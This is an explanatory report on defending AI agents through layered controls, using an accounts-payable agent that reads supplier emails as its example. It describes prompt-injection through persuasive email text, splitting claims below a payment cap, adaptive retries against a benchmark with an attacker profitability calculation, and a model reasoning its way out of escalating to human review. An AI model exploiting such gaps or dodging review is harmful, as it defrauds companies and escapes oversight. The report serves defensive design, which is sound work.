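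### Which layers add most to each other

Two layers complement each other best when they use different information, work by different mechanisms and answer to different people. Some pairs from the accounts-payable example show how much this varies:

| Pair of layers | What could defeat both | Value of having both |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models that read the supplier's email | Persuasive text, or a shared misreading | Low to moderate |
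| The same cap in the harness and the payment system | An ambiguous rule | High against a hijacked harness, none against a badly written rule |
| A model that reads the email and a cap in the payment system | Many small false invoices that look genuine | High, because the cap ignores the email's wording |
| A match with the delivery record and a phone call to the warehouse | A false delivery record, if the warehouse reads from the same record | High only if someone checks the goods |
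| Payment limits and a separate log that the agent cannot alter | One administrator's account with control of both | High if different people hold the accounts |

The Technology Policy Institute's summary gives a technical example of the same principle. Cognition, which makes coding agents, recommends virtual machines over containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system. One flaw in that core could therefore expose ten agents even if each ran in its own container.

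A cap limits the loss when an attack succeeds, a benefit that the percentages above don't measure. This limit holds whether the filters in front of the cap miss 0.1% of attacks or all of them. Filters lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and are best used to reduce the many small losses that the cap permits.

Anthropic takes a similar view in its reply to NIST. It divides an agent system into the model, the tools, the harness and the execution environment, and argues that controls at these levels are not interchangeable. It recommends using different kinds of controls rather than adding more of one kind.

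### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic's zero trust guide suggests choosing among controls by asking whether each makes an attack impossible or just tedious. According to notes on the guide's published excerpt, Anthropic counts rate limits, unusual network ports, extra steps between systems and login codes sent by text message as friction. Such obstacles often made human attackers give up, but an attacking agent has "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost", so Anthropic expects the obstacles to become less effective.

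The controls that pass include credentials tied to hardware, tokens that expire, cryptographic identities and network connections that don't exist. In doubtful cases, the guide recommends removing a capability rather than slowing it down. The missing account-number field passes easily, because the agent can't fill in a field that the tool doesn't have, however long it tries.

Other controls are harder to sort. An expiring token is impossible to use after it expires, but until then a thief only has to act quickly. The accounts-payable company's €5,000 approval threshold makes a single large payment impossible without approval, but someone can still split the claim into smaller amounts with more work. The test works best when the company applies it to a specific effect, such as "more than €5,000 leaves on one order without approval", rather than to a control in general.

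Resilient Cyber lists rate limits among an agent's hard boundaries because software enforces them whatever the model does. The guide lists them as friction because an attacker can wait them out. Both are right, since even a perfectly enforced limit may only slow an attack down.

### Where delay still has value

A delay is useful only if someone checks the action during it. If the company holds each new supplier's first payment for 24 hours, a patient attacker can wait, but staff have a day to phone the supplier and cancel the payment if it is fraudulent. If nobody checks, the hold stops no fraud and makes honest suppliers wait for their money.

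Limiting attempts also helps when each attempt has a small chance of success. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 tries that adapted to earlier results. If the accounts-payable agent accepted five invoices a day from each supplier, one dishonest supplier would need 20 days to make 100 tries, which gives staff time to notice a strange run of invoices. The limit helps little if an attacker controls many suppliers' mailboxes, and not at all if nobody is monitoring the invoices.

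Attackers have budgets as well. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, objects that attacking agents consume tokens and tokens cost money, although its author accepts the guide's argument as probably true enough for now. The benchmark figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose each try costs the attacker €1 and a success brings in one payment of €5,000. A hundred tries cost €100 and have about a 5.5% chance of success, so the expected return is:

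0.055 × €5,000 = €275

At €1 per try, the attack is profitable. It would stop being profitable if each try cost more than €2.75, or if the largest payment allowed without approval were below about €1,800. The €1 is an invented figure and a benchmark differs from a real invoice system, so these numbers only illustrate how the cost per try and the payment cap affect profitability. Friction deters an attacker who wants money when it costs them more than the attack is worth, and a lower cap reduces the friction needed. It won't deter someone willing to spend any amount to cause damage.

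Delay can hurt the defender too. According to Pomerium, because attackers now turn published patches into working attacks within hours, the guide recommends installing signed software updates automatically wherever the company could tolerate an update that goes wrong. The company can install security patches at once and still follow OpenAI's advice to review new tool actions before agents can use them, if the harness blocks any new field or action until its owner has classified it.

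### What the guide's tiers mean

The guide sorts its controls into three tiers of maturity, but accounts differ on their names. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes the guide's prediction that the Advanced tier will become the Enterprise standard. Resilient Cyber also uses the names Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium's names are more likely to be the guide's own, because the quotation fits them.

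"Advanced" is the middle tier in one scheme and the top tier in the other. According to the guide, each tier's requirements are also expected to move down a level over time. A buyer's contract should therefore name the required controls rather than the tier.

In Pomerium's summary, even the entry tier requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and denial of access by default. Permanent access keys no longer qualify, even if the company changes them regularly. The middle tier adds a sandbox for each agent and logs that nobody can alter. The top tier rechecks authority at every action and protects running programs with processor hardware, as Airlock does. The accounts-payable company's five-minute payment credential meets the entry tier's requirement for tokens and comes close to the top tier's requirement for authority.

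According to the summary, the guide recommends that software handle record-keeping during an incident and people decide on containment, yet its middle tier includes automatic containment. For payments, the company could let software suspend the agent, since a pause is easy to reverse, and let staff decide whether to restart it.

### Adapt, contain or complain

According to the Technology Policy Institute, NIST received more than 80 substantive replies, and the most common position was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view. The associations generally wanted voluntary guidance, and one warned that rules written for the largest firms could shut out small developers. Extending existing frameworks benefits companies that already own security products and compliance programmes, as well as their customers, who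 can start from controls their staff understand.

Agreement on old principles doesn't settle which layer should provide most of the protection. Several respondents, including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, want at least one layer to enforce fixed rules outside the model. Others cite research in which adaptive attacks beat defences more than 90% of the time. Anthropic would design containment first, then use training and filters to steer the agent inside it. Microsoft favours the application layer and says code must determine when a person reviews an action, because a model given that choice could reason its way out of escalating.

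There is a good case for putting structural limits first for consequential actions, because filters tend to fail on the same persuasive text, while a boundary that takes no account of the text fails for other reasons. However, hard limits are easy to write for payments but not for an agent whose work is open-ended, and Anthropic accepts that broader agents rely more on other layers. Structural limits also leave much of the work to the customer, while the vendor is responsible for filters and training.

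Critics of the new frameworks concentrate on Anthropic's guide. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticises it for naming no authors, citing no sources and skipping from a 1994 doctoral thesis to NIST's 2020 publication in its history. That omits John Kindervag, who popularised the zero trust model at the research firm Forrester in 2010, and the earlier campaign against reliance on network perimeters. The review also disputes the guide's claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. That date applies to the Department of Defense and covers 91 specific activities, while civilian agencies had initial goals for 2024.

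These errors don't affect whether an expiring token works. According to the same review, the guide's security content is competent and its test is worth keeping. The missing sources matter more for claims readers can't easily check, such as how quickly friction loses its value.

*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* makes the more substantive criticism that the guide is strong on identity, credentials and sandboxes but incomplete on what the paper calls execution authority, the decision that one agent may take one action in one task with one set of data. The paper proposes a separate authority that issues a short-lived grant for each operation, such as validating invoice 123, and a tool executor that refuses anything outside the grant. The payment credential and checkpoint described earlier serve much the same purpose. The guide's top tier seems to cover part of the gap by making a fresh check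 at every action, so the criticism applies mainly to companies that stop at a lower tier.

### How many companies have these layers

Figures on adoption are much weaker than the advice. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* quotes a February 2026 Help Net Security article, which reported that most organisations planned to use agents in their business functions and that 29% said they were prepared to secure them. The 29% figure is self-reported, and a company can feel ready with only a filter and a written policy. It doesn't show how many organisations have a payment limit outside the model or have ever tested one.

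According to Resilient Cyber, the groundwork is probably not in place even for human users. Its author, who spent years working with US federal agencies, thinks most organisations are still in the first two of the four stages in the government's zero trust maturity model, and he blames old systems, tight budgets and internal politics. He thinks large private firms are little better off. These are a practitioner's judgements, without survey data.

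The evidence would be stronger if auditors repeated the direct tests of each boundary at many companies and published how often a forbidden request went through.
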